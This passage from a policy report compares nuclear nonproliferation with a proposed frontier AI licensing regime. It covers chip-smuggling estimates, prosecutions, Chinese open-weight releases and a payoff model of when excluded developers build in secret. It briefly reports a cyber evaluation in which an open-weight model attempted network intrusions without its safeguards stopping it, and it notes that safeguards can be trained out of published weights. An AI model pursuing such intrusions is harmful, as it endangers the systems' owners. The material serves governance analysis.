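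Dependence on Washington usually comes with American protection, which also makes a bomb less necessary. Miller's timing helps separate the effects of dependence and protection, because the alliances were mostly older than the sanctions laws, but not completely, because export controls tightened in the same years. Julia Macdonald finds his case on sanctions "convincing" in H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Roundtable 11-9*, a scholarly discussion of the book that grew out of this research. Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* gives American coercion a smaller role. According to Paul van Hooft's summary for HCSS (2020), Lanoszka argues that an ally's economic or technological reliance on its protector does more to halt a programme. He agrees with Miller that it is easier to deter a programme than to end one.

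This would suggest that enforcers should threaten an excluded developer before it has spent much, and that threats will work only on developers that need something from the enforcers. South Korea needed something from the United States, but North Korea needed very little from it, and China was unwilling to withhold enough of what North Korea needed.

### Cheating without a closed tier

A state may cheat on a treaty even when it has the same rights as every other member. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons for all its members. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodian governments, yet it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while bound by the treaty. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines.

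The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so nobody had a right to check whether the Soviet Union was complying, and other governments had only hints of its biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists believed them. The programme's extent became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

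Baker's study covers further treaties that treat their parties as equals, and they allow a rough comparison.

| Treaty | Permanently privileged members | Routine inspections | Serious secret cheating, known or alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five | Declared sites; almost anywhere under the Additional Protocol | Seven members pursued weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | None | The Soviet programme, and smaller ones |
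| INF Treaty, on medium-range missiles | None | Declared sites, until 2001 | A US accusation that Russia developed a banned missile |
| START I and New START, on long-range weapons | None | Declared sites | No allegation |

Four cases are too few to establish a cause, and a treaty with 185 excluded members has more chances to go wrong than one between two governments. But equal terms didn't prevent the worst case in the table, the Soviet Union's, and the lack of inspectors probably explains more of it than resentment does. The Soviet Union had a powerful rival, doubted that the Americans had stopped, and ran little risk of discovery.

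### Exclusion, threats and alliances

Judging by the dates, exclusion was probably not a main reason states wanted the bomb. Israel, India and Sweden had all begun work or serious planning before the treaty closed the nuclear tier, for reasons to do with their neighbours. If exclusion had created the desire, new programmes should have multiplied after 1970, but they nearly ceased after about 1980. Sanctions and alliances also discouraged new programmes in those years, so they could have masked a small effect of exclusion.

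India offers the best evidence that a state close to having nuclear weapons may hurry to get them when it expects to lose the chance. Its governments have always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it discriminates. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, and in 1996 diplomats finished negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests that could not take effect unless India ratified it. Indian officials objected loudly, and India tested in 1998. But India also had other reasons to test. China had nuclear weapons, Pakistan had a nuclear programme, and India's new governing party had promised the bomb in its manifesto.

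Exclusion seems to have affected how states pursued weapons more than whether they wanted them. Narang attributes the choice to hide largely to fear of outside intervention, which the treaty makes more likely by turning a weapons programme into a violation that the Security Council can take up. But exclusion alone doesn't explain how states pursued weapons. India, Pakistan and Iraq were all outside the five states permitted to have them. India sprinted once it was strong enough, Pakistan relied on American tolerance during the war in Afghanistan, and Iraq, which had neither advantage, hid. In the decision model, all three were in the same closed tier but had different values of r.

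### Where the comparison with AI holds

The comparison is easiest to defend for physical inputs. Making weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in building a bomb, and the largest AI training runs also need a scarce input, advanced chips. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because so few companies can make the best ones. But they are much harder to control in another, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip, while plutonium gives off radiation and enrichment scatters telltale particles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that experts can check a nuclear measurement against an objective standard, while no test of an AI system's dangers is yet as widely accepted.

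Physics also fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, though inspectors may argue about whether it is 8 kg or 2 kg. For AI, Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. An inspector who learns to find clusters of 10,000 chips may therefore soon have to look for clusters of 1,000.

The two cases differ more in *commercial value*. A country that gives up the bomb can still sell electricity from its reactors, and the treaty could offer civilian technology because the weapon and the power station are different products. With frontier AI, the dangerous system and the valuable one may be the same model. Even for reactors, the excluded states feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and Baker reports that the nuclear-weapon states' offer to have their own commercial plants inspected was critical to the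 negotiations. The resentment would be greater for AI. But hiding a commercial AI system also means losing revenue, which was never true of a bomb, so a closed AI tier might produce more developers who want to be let in and a smaller proportion who work in secret.

The NPT binds governments, most of which own or closely supervise their nuclear industries. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government could comply in good faith while a company on its territory broke the rules. This problem is not entirely new, because safeguards already reach private nuclear operators through duties that each state imposes at home. A company is also less able than a state to resist enforcement, at least where its own government wants the rules kept.

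The nuclear experience is discouraging on speed. Secret weapons programmes generally ran for years, sometimes decades, so inspections every few months were a reasonable way to watch for diversion. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the standard text of the Additional Protocol, and each country then had to ratify its own protocol. If the computing needed for a given AI capability halved every 8.4 months, it would fall about 380-fold in six years. AI inspectors might therefore not have the time that nuclear inspectors had to learn from a near miss.

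The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on copying. Khan's blueprints spread easily, but every customer still had to build thousands of centrifuges and find its own uranium, and Libya never got that far. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Disarmament is also harder to confirm for AI. Inspectors could check South Africa's records against its uranium, but a developer that has deleted a model can't prove that no copy survives.

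Baker knew of most of these differences and was still cautiously optimistic. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI and considered only training on very large numbers of specialised chips. Within that scope, he concludes that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems to a size that nuclear inspectors have managed. Engineers would have to find secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing a developer's secrets. Governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen later, which is how all the strongest nuclear systems developed.

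Cost need not be the obstacle to inspecting AI data centres. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, roughly 0.02% of what four American technology companies expected to invest in 2026. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear plants. He is less sure that governments will want to pay it. Nuclear inspection followed Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and AI had caused nothing comparable when he wrote.

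His optimism also concerns states that have agreed to inspection. For those outside an agreement, the nuclear system relied on spies, defectors, supplier controls and the threat of force. These stopped most hidden programmes, but the programmes were large and slow and employed many people who might talk. An AI project with a small staff in a few ordinary buildings would be harder to detect.

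## What AI developers have done under chip and model restrictions

Since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, Chinese AI developers and the traders who supply them have often hidden where their chips came from. The developers have rarely hidden their models, and most of the leading ones publish their weights. This is the largest record of how excluded AI developers behave, but it is only partial evidence about whether closed licensing would encourage secret development, because the chip controls stop Chinese companies from buying certain hardware and don't forbid them to train frontier models.

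### How many chips smugglers moved

CNAS (2023) forecast in October that people linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Gregory Allen wrote in testimony to the House science committee that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. In summer 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

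The forecast soon looked low. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for unknown quantities, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and adds up the results. It covers two smuggling routes. Shell companies can buy small lots from resellers in third countries, or smugglers can set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the stock to China. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

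Epoch AI's later estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It combines two estimates of the same total. One uses indictments and press reports to estimate how many chips were diverted from the legitimate supply chain, and has a median of 530,000. The other uses the number of sellers in China and the volumes they handle, and has a median of 700,000. The agreement between them offers limited reassurance, since the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom.

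An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk made a third estimate. The table gives all three in H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

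ChinaTalk projected forward from the CNAS figure, and Epoch based its count of sellers largely on the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent. A wrong guess about the number of sellers would affect every row.

Two cases, one involving servers from Super Micro Computer and the other involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diverted shipments. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

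The biggest unknown is how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the alleged total by Epoch's median estimate gives a higher share, 45%, because Epoch discounts the allegations before using them. Investigators who catch a repeat seller can also trace that seller's earlier shipments, which raises the share they find but comes too late to stop those deliveries.

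Epoch's central estimate is that chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling lawfully to China, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July. Epoch attributes part of the increase to the rule change. This is the best observed evidence that closing a lawful route sends some buyers to a secret one, but it is only a correlation in time. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips also reached the market around then, and buyers wanted them whether or not they could get an H20.

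Smugglers' prices also give a rough idea of what hidden hardware costs. Epoch puts resale prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, servers with a list price of around $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. In another, servers worth about $50 million sold for more than twice that. Some of the markup reflects scarcity. It also can't always have been large, since the Financial Times found in September 2024 that Nvidia chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States.

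The markup corresponds to C in the decision model, which is the extra spending that secrecy requires. Suppose the hardware costs 2 units at list price and the finished capability is worth 10. A 28% markup adds 0.56. When the response is strong and detection is weak, this leaves the covert payoff at 2.60, still above the payoff of 2 from complying. If the price doubles, the covert payoff drops to 1.16 and the developer complies. The current smuggling markup could therefore deter a project with a thin margin, but a government that valued the capability highly would pay it.

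### What prosecutors found

The largest criminal case concerns servers that Super Micro is widely believed to have made. The US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that two company insiders and a broker had a firm in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, then sent many of them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The manufacturer's auditors allegedly found thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse, some of which the defendants later reused for a Commerce Department inspection.

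The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges. The company is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

The alleged scheme began around October 2023, the month the United States tightened the controls, and the indictment came 29 months later. In Gan's model, inspectors have 12 months from the start of a pause to find a secret advance. The 29-month figure somewhat overstates the enforcers' delay, because Commerce had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer well before the charges became public. But the false servers point to a risk for any AI agreement that relies on visits. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers may confirm the presence of chips that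 left months ago, so switching the machines on would be a better test.

A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling offences. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. Prosecutors have also charged a California businessman over a $300 million scheme, and he has pleaded not guilty.

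When the Justice Department announced the Super Micro and Houston cases, it described routes, payments and false labels, but not what anyone had trained on the chips. The people it charged were mostly traders, although one complaint mentions employees of an unnamed Chinese AI company. Not every known buyer was an AI laboratory. One reported order, for $120 million of servers, came from a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and Nvidia staff visited to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, and sellers there advertise openly while hiding their business from American officials and suppliers.

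Penalties have probably done little to discourage chip smuggling so far. CNAS estimated in 2025 that the smugglers in three reported cases had likely made about $140 million in profit, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

### Renting, weaker chips and domestic chips

Chinese companies had lawful alternatives to smuggled chips and used them on a large scale. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. These H20s had about a third of the computing power of the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

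Renting may have provided even more computing power. Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, Chinese customers could generally use chips in foreign data centres. Epoch's estimates exclude this capacity. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and others to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed person cited in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026). That is more than the value of all the servers in the Super Micro case. A New York Times analysis of trade records traced Nvidia-based servers from a California company, Aivres, to two Malaysian firms that provided cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance.

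On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on its blacklist. Its filing cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Alibaba said that listing Apex was a mistake and that Apex had never diverted controlled chips. If Alibaba is right, the department has punished a company for using a route that was open when it signed the contracts, but if the department is right, a lawful rental business also served as cover for smuggling. In either case, an outsider cannot fully determine where the chips are from a rental contract that names a customer.

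Ownership can be equally hard to trace. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) traced Aivres and another Nvidia customer, RiCloud AI, to Chinese parent companies. Aivres changed its name from Inspur after Washington blacklisted Inspur companies in China. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist, and the government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing. Nvidia used to report its sales by billing address. Switching to the location of the customer's headquarters added $7.9 billion to its reported 2024 sales to Chinese firms. The increase came from the change in reporting, not from smuggling.

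Chinese chips were a weak substitute in the early years. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by early 2025 and found that two of them were trained on Chinese chips. The count includes only models whose developers disclosed their chips, and developers that used smuggled chips had good reason not to disclose them. The count is also too old to judge Chinese hardware by at the end of 2026.

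The size of the rental market suggests that large companies would rather pay for a lawful route than run a secret one, even when the lawful route is inconvenient and far from home. The November 2026 rule closes much of that market. The case that exclusion leads to secrecy will be much stronger if smuggling rises in 2027 among the companies that used to rent, and weaker if they make do with fewer chips or buy Chinese ones.

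### Why Chinese developers publish their models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all released open-weight models that compete with many of the models American companies sell. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 27 July. ByteDance keeps its best models closed and sells access to them, and Alibaba has kept several of its largest closed, but both companies advertise these models.

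Publishing a model lets a developer with few chips reach users it could not otherwise serve. People can run the model on their own hardware, including in countries where the developer has no data centre and may not be trusted with their data. Some of these users are American, and in July 2026 the Little Tech Association wrote to the US government on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking it to keep foreign open-weight models available to American builders. Publishing brings in less money than a paid service because anyone can host the model, but it creates customers for support, later models and hosted versions.

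Releasing models openly also helps with recruiting. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that giving work away earns a company respect and attracts people to it. He also thought that keeping a model closed would protect a lead only briefly. DeepSeek published detailed papers along with its model weights, which fits the recruiting motive, though founders tend to describe their own motives favorably.

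China's State Council also encouraged open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how governments elsewhere have begun to treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American restrictions. This gives Beijing a diplomatic reason to let developers keep releasing them.

According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, released his latest model openly and argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others made a similar argument outside China in a statement published on 24 July 2026. They said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

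The argument is strongest when attackers already have comparable models, because withholding another one then mostly hurts defenders, especially in countries that a closed tier shuts out. It is weaker when a release gives attackers something new. Anyone with the weights can train away the model's safeguards, defenders need time to fix the flaws it finds, and nobody can recall the model. Tang has a commercial interest in open release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have one in restricting it. The two American companies were making their own case about Chinese open-weight models to officials in Washington that same week.

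Tang's policy does help with the problem of secrecy, though. Anyone can test a published model, so the regime's members know that Zhipu can build something at least that capable. But the policy also greatly weakens a closed tier, because any other excluded actor, including one that does want to hide, can build on Zhipu's model.

### Disputed training on rivals' outputs

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. In a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately. It added that web pages in its training data contained text from OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers for training without permission,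 in a total of more than 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's article was about OpenAI's models and does not settle the complaint about Claude.

The accuser and the accused compete for the same customers. The accused company can't examine the accuser's records of who used its service, and only the accused company knows what went into its training data. Similar answers from two models prove little, because both were trained on much of the same internet text, including a great deal written by older models.

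If the accusations are true, developers hid where an input came from and then published what they made with it, as in the chip trade. If so, they would also have built less capable models without access to the American ones. A regime that cut off such access would then slow excluded developers more than chip controls alone do, and would give them another reason to disguise what they were doing.

### How far open-weight models trail

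Outsiders can at least measure a gap when models are published. In October 2025, Epoch used its general capability index to estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate averages over many kinds of task and predates Kimi K3.

The lag was clearer on cyber tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* summarises a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July 2026. In one benchmark, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the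 41 tasks.

The evaluators also gave the models a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through.

| Simulated network with 32 steps | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7, for the strongest |

A model that anyone can download occasionally broke into a weakly defended network from start to finish, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary attacker using a closed model through its normal service would meet refusals, so for that attacker the real-world gap between open and closed models is smaller than the table suggests.

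A closed tier built around cyber capability would therefore have protected a real advantage in July 2026, but it is unclear for how long. The open-weight score on the exploit benchmark had just risen by a third over the previous best, though the margin of error is wide because the score is based on 41 tasks.

### Why hidden projects would be missing from this record

A published model shows only a minimum for what its developer can build. Moonshot could have a stronger model that only its staff use, and neither the benchmark nor the published weights would reveal it. This wouldn't be unusual, since American companies have unreleased models.

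The smuggling record has the same defect in a worse form. It contains shippers whom prosecutors caught, sellers who talked to reporters, and advertisements. Laboratories that obtained their chips quietly, hired only people they trusted and published nothing would be absent, however many there were. If ten groups had started secret frontier projects since 2022 and enforcers had stopped three, the record would contain only those three failures and would make secrecy look hopeless.

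The chip estimates put some limit on the size of a hidden project. Epoch's median estimate for all computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is about what xAI, a single American developer, had at the time. Much of the trade reached China in small lots, and one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. A hidden project on the scale of the American frontier would have had to gather a large part of the smuggled stock in one place, or run on chips China had obtained legally or made at home. A smaller project could still have been dangerous, but it would probably have been behind the American frontier.

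Chinese developers' current behavior is also a poor guide to how they would behave under a full regime. American officials can't shut down a training run in Hangzhou, and Chinese law doesn't forbid one. In the decision model, r, the chance that a response to a known project succeeds, is therefore close to zero. With the usual values, building openly is worth 10 and building in secret 7, so the developer has no reason to hide its work. Chinese chip buyers, by contrast, have good reason to disguise their purchases, because an American supplier will refuse a buyer it knows to be Chinese.

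If a treaty banned unlicensed training and its members could stop 80% of the projects they knew about, but detection stayed weak, the same developer that publishes everything today would prefer to hide its AI model as well as its chips. Secrecy was most beneficial under these conditions in the theoretical model. Evidence since 2022 shows excluded actors hiding the activity that others can block and being open about the one that others can't, as the theoretical model predicts. But no one has yet observed how they respond to a ban on development itself, so the prediction about a treaty rests on the model alone.

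### Allies after June 2026

When the United States restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses in allied countries that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

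*Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, compares this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after ending that practice it kept the power to deny the service in a crisis. To avoid depending on GPS, Europe developed Galileo, China developed BeiDou and Russia restored its own GLONASS network, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. America's European allies developed their system despite its assurances, and did so openly despite early objections from Washington.

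Allied AI programmes have been just as public, although most of the spending began before June and so wasn't a response to the shutdown. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024. It accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt campus. The European Union hopes to build four or five large centres with about 100,000 processors each. It would import all of the processors, and the centres together would have fewer than the 550,000 at one existing American site, Colossus 2.

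Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are credibly on the way to frontier capability of their own. In an index of national programmes that they cite, about 70% of projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies often ends up depending on American chips instead.

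They recommend cheaper infrastructure under national control, costing tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services. They also advise governments to keep lawful copies of the weights and the machines to run them, so that they don't depend on a download site or a foreign service. This is hedging in Narang's sense, because the state obeys the rules while reducing the harm it would suffer from losing access. In the decision model, hedging protects B, the value of complying, in case a supplier changes its mind.

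Other countries' use of Chinese open-weight models as a hedge depends on Chinese policy as well as American policy. China has restricted exports of some AI technologies since 2020, when it added certain recommendation algorithms and interactive interfaces to its export control list. In the summer of 2026, it still let its companies publish the weights of frontier-class models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this could change, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. If China stopped the releases, other countries could keep using the copies they already had but would not get newer versions.

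American companies mostly responded to the Commerce Department's use of export-control powers in June by asking for clearer rules. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. TechCentral points out that the proposal would leave Commerce's powers in place. It also gives countries outside the United States no say in which models they can have, so allies seeking guaranteed access would still have only an American promise.

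### Staying just under a threshold

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just under American export limits. When the controls of October 2022 covered its A100 and H100, it sold China versions with slower connections between chips, the A800 and H800. The US government restricted those a year later, and Nvidia produced the H20. All of this was lawful and public, and regulators kept tightening the limits, but each new version gave Chinese developers a year or more of supply. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

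Training thresholds might also tempt developers to stay just below them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and several American rules and proposals use 10²⁶. A developer might plan a run of 9×10²⁵ FLOP to stay under the higher threshold, and if many did so, estimates of training compute would bunch just below it. Economists look for similar bunching in reported incomes to detect people avoiding a higher tax bracket.

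This test is much harder to carry out for AI. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, and an outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A run of 9×10²⁵ FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5×10²⁵ to 1.8×10²⁶, on either side of a 10²⁶ threshold. A model can also fall under a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, based on its published size and the amount of text it trained on. That is a third of the European threshold, but a company short of chips would have wanted a run that small anyway.

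## How licence design changes the incentive to hide

The designers of a licensing regime can decide what outsiders gain by complying, how hard inspectors look for secret projects, and what happens to a developer that admits to one. How much a rival values frontier AI is outside their control. Governments have tried few of these design choices on AI, so most of the figures below come from the decision model. These figures show the direction and rough size of an effect under invented payoffs.

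In the case of a strong response (V = 10, L = 5, k = 0.3, r = 0.8), covert development is worth 7 − 9.6d and compliance is worth B. The developer complies once the chance of timely discovery, d, exceeds

(7 − B) / 9.6

| Value of complying (B) | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 10% |

Each extra unit of benefit offered to outsiders replaces about ten percentage points of detection. Offering more benefit is attractive when a state admits no inspectors, because detection there is hard to improve. But enforcers can't tell which outsiders would otherwise build in secret. If two of ten would, raising the benefit, B, by 2 for all ten provides 20 units of benefit to change two decisions. An outsider that understands this may also threaten to build in secret to get a better offer.

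### A published route of entry

Giving developers a way to qualify for a licence raises B, the value of complying, for every developer that might qualify. If a licence is worth 6 and complying without one is worth 2, a 50% chance of approval raises the expected value of compliance from 2 to 4. The probability of detection needed to deter secret development then falls from 52% to 31%.

The developer has to believe it has a chance of approval, and secret criteria make that hard. A developer that never applies faces a 40% chance of discovery and can expect a payoff of 3.16 from a covert project. If it applies and the regulator refuses, enforcers know to watch it. Its chance of discovery rises to 70%, and its best option is to comply for a payoff of 2. Applying is therefore the better choice only if the developer sees at least a 29% chance of approval. Published standards let it work out that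 chance and improve it by spending money on safety, but if the standards are secret, it can't tell whether the spending would help.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar complaint in June 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved, so the administration would refuse every request. He was too pessimistic about the refusals, since officials approved the wide release of GPT-5.6 about two weeks later, but not about the lack of known criteria.

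In a letter of 3 August published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators warned that developers would delay releases or move resources away from frontier work, and that customers and allies would hedge by using Chinese models. Their evidence for hedging was thin, and included the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after the June controls on Anthropic's models. They also predicted that people would switch to open alternatives, which is different from building in secret. The senators asked for published standards, deadlines, a chance for companies to submit technical evidence, and a way to appeal.

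Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that for decades export-control rules have publicly listed the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that bring a product under control, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. An AI regulator could likewise publish what triggers a review and keep its tests secret.

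Deadlines also help applicants, but they can force a regulator to decide too early. As *Certified Safe* recounts, a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

An open licence also needs staff to process applications. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The American centre had no permanent director in November. If a regulator takes two years to read an application, the published route is of little use to a company whose model will be out of date within a year.

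### Chips for Peace and the benefits of staying out

Outsiders that will never hold a licence can still receive something for their restraint. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, with three commitments. Members would hold domestic frontier AI to common safety standards. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise gain little. They would work together to keep chips, cloud computing and high-risk models from states outside the agreement.

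Most states willing to accept this package could join, although O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit non-democracies. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. In the decision model, sharing raises B and the threat of expulsion raises L.

Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, support for building local expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead the design of these benefits. Some people in poorer countries think the nuclear agency's sharing programmes fell short, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. CNAS (2025) makes a narrower recommendation that the US government support access to useful AI applications abroad, so that fewer countries want their own frontier computing. This could satisfy a government that wants better hospitals,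 but it offers much less to one that wants AI for its armed forces or fears its supplier.

O'Keefe also warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. A state could also stay in the agreement and accept the benefits while running a secret project. The next table adds a package worth 2 to the original 2 and varies what happens to that package when the recipient cheats.

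| What a secret cheat gets from the package | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because cheating means forgoing it from the start | 31% |
| All of it, until enforcers discover the project | 43% |
| All of it, even after discovery | 52% |

If a state caught cheating can keep all the benefits of membership, those benefits don't lower the chance of detection needed to deter it. The form of a benefit therefore matters as much as its size. Belfield describes two ways to share a jointly trained model. Users could reach it through an online interface, or a licensed organisation in each participating state could hold a copy and serve users from there, which might be faster and more efficient. Members can shut off an online service within minutes, but they can't recall a copy. Similarly, they can stop renting out supervised computing capacity in their own data centres far more easily than they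 can retrieve chips from another country.

Benefits that are easy to withdraw are also harder to rely on. In June 2026 foreign businesses lost access to two American models overnight, although they had done nothing wrong. If a state sees an even chance of losing the package despite complying, the extra 2 is worth only 1, and the chance of detection needed to deter secret development rises from 31% to 42%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists among its open questions what others could do if a party with sole control of AI development broke an agreement. Having several independent suppliers would make an arbitrary cut-off harder, but those suppliers would also have to act together to punish a state that did cheat.

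Benefits might also help a recipient break out later, as critics of civilian nuclear assistance have argued about reactors. Engineers who learn to adapt and run large models acquire some of the skills a secret project needs. If that experience let a smaller team do the work, and the chance of detection fell from 40% to 30% as a result, covert development would be worth 4.12, slightly more than complying and receiving the package. Online access and cash carry less of this risk than chips, weights or technical training, though a recipient can still use a rented model to generate training data for a new one.

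### Limits that bind licence holders too

An excluded state may fear what licensed rivals will do with their advantage. In the earlier example, a state with this fear valued compliance (B) at −3, so the required chance of detection is 104%, which is impossible. If limits on the licence holders removed the fear and brought B back to 2, a 52% chance would be enough.

Equal limits would not remove every motive for cheating, since the Soviet Union cheated on a biological weapons treaty that bound everyone equally.

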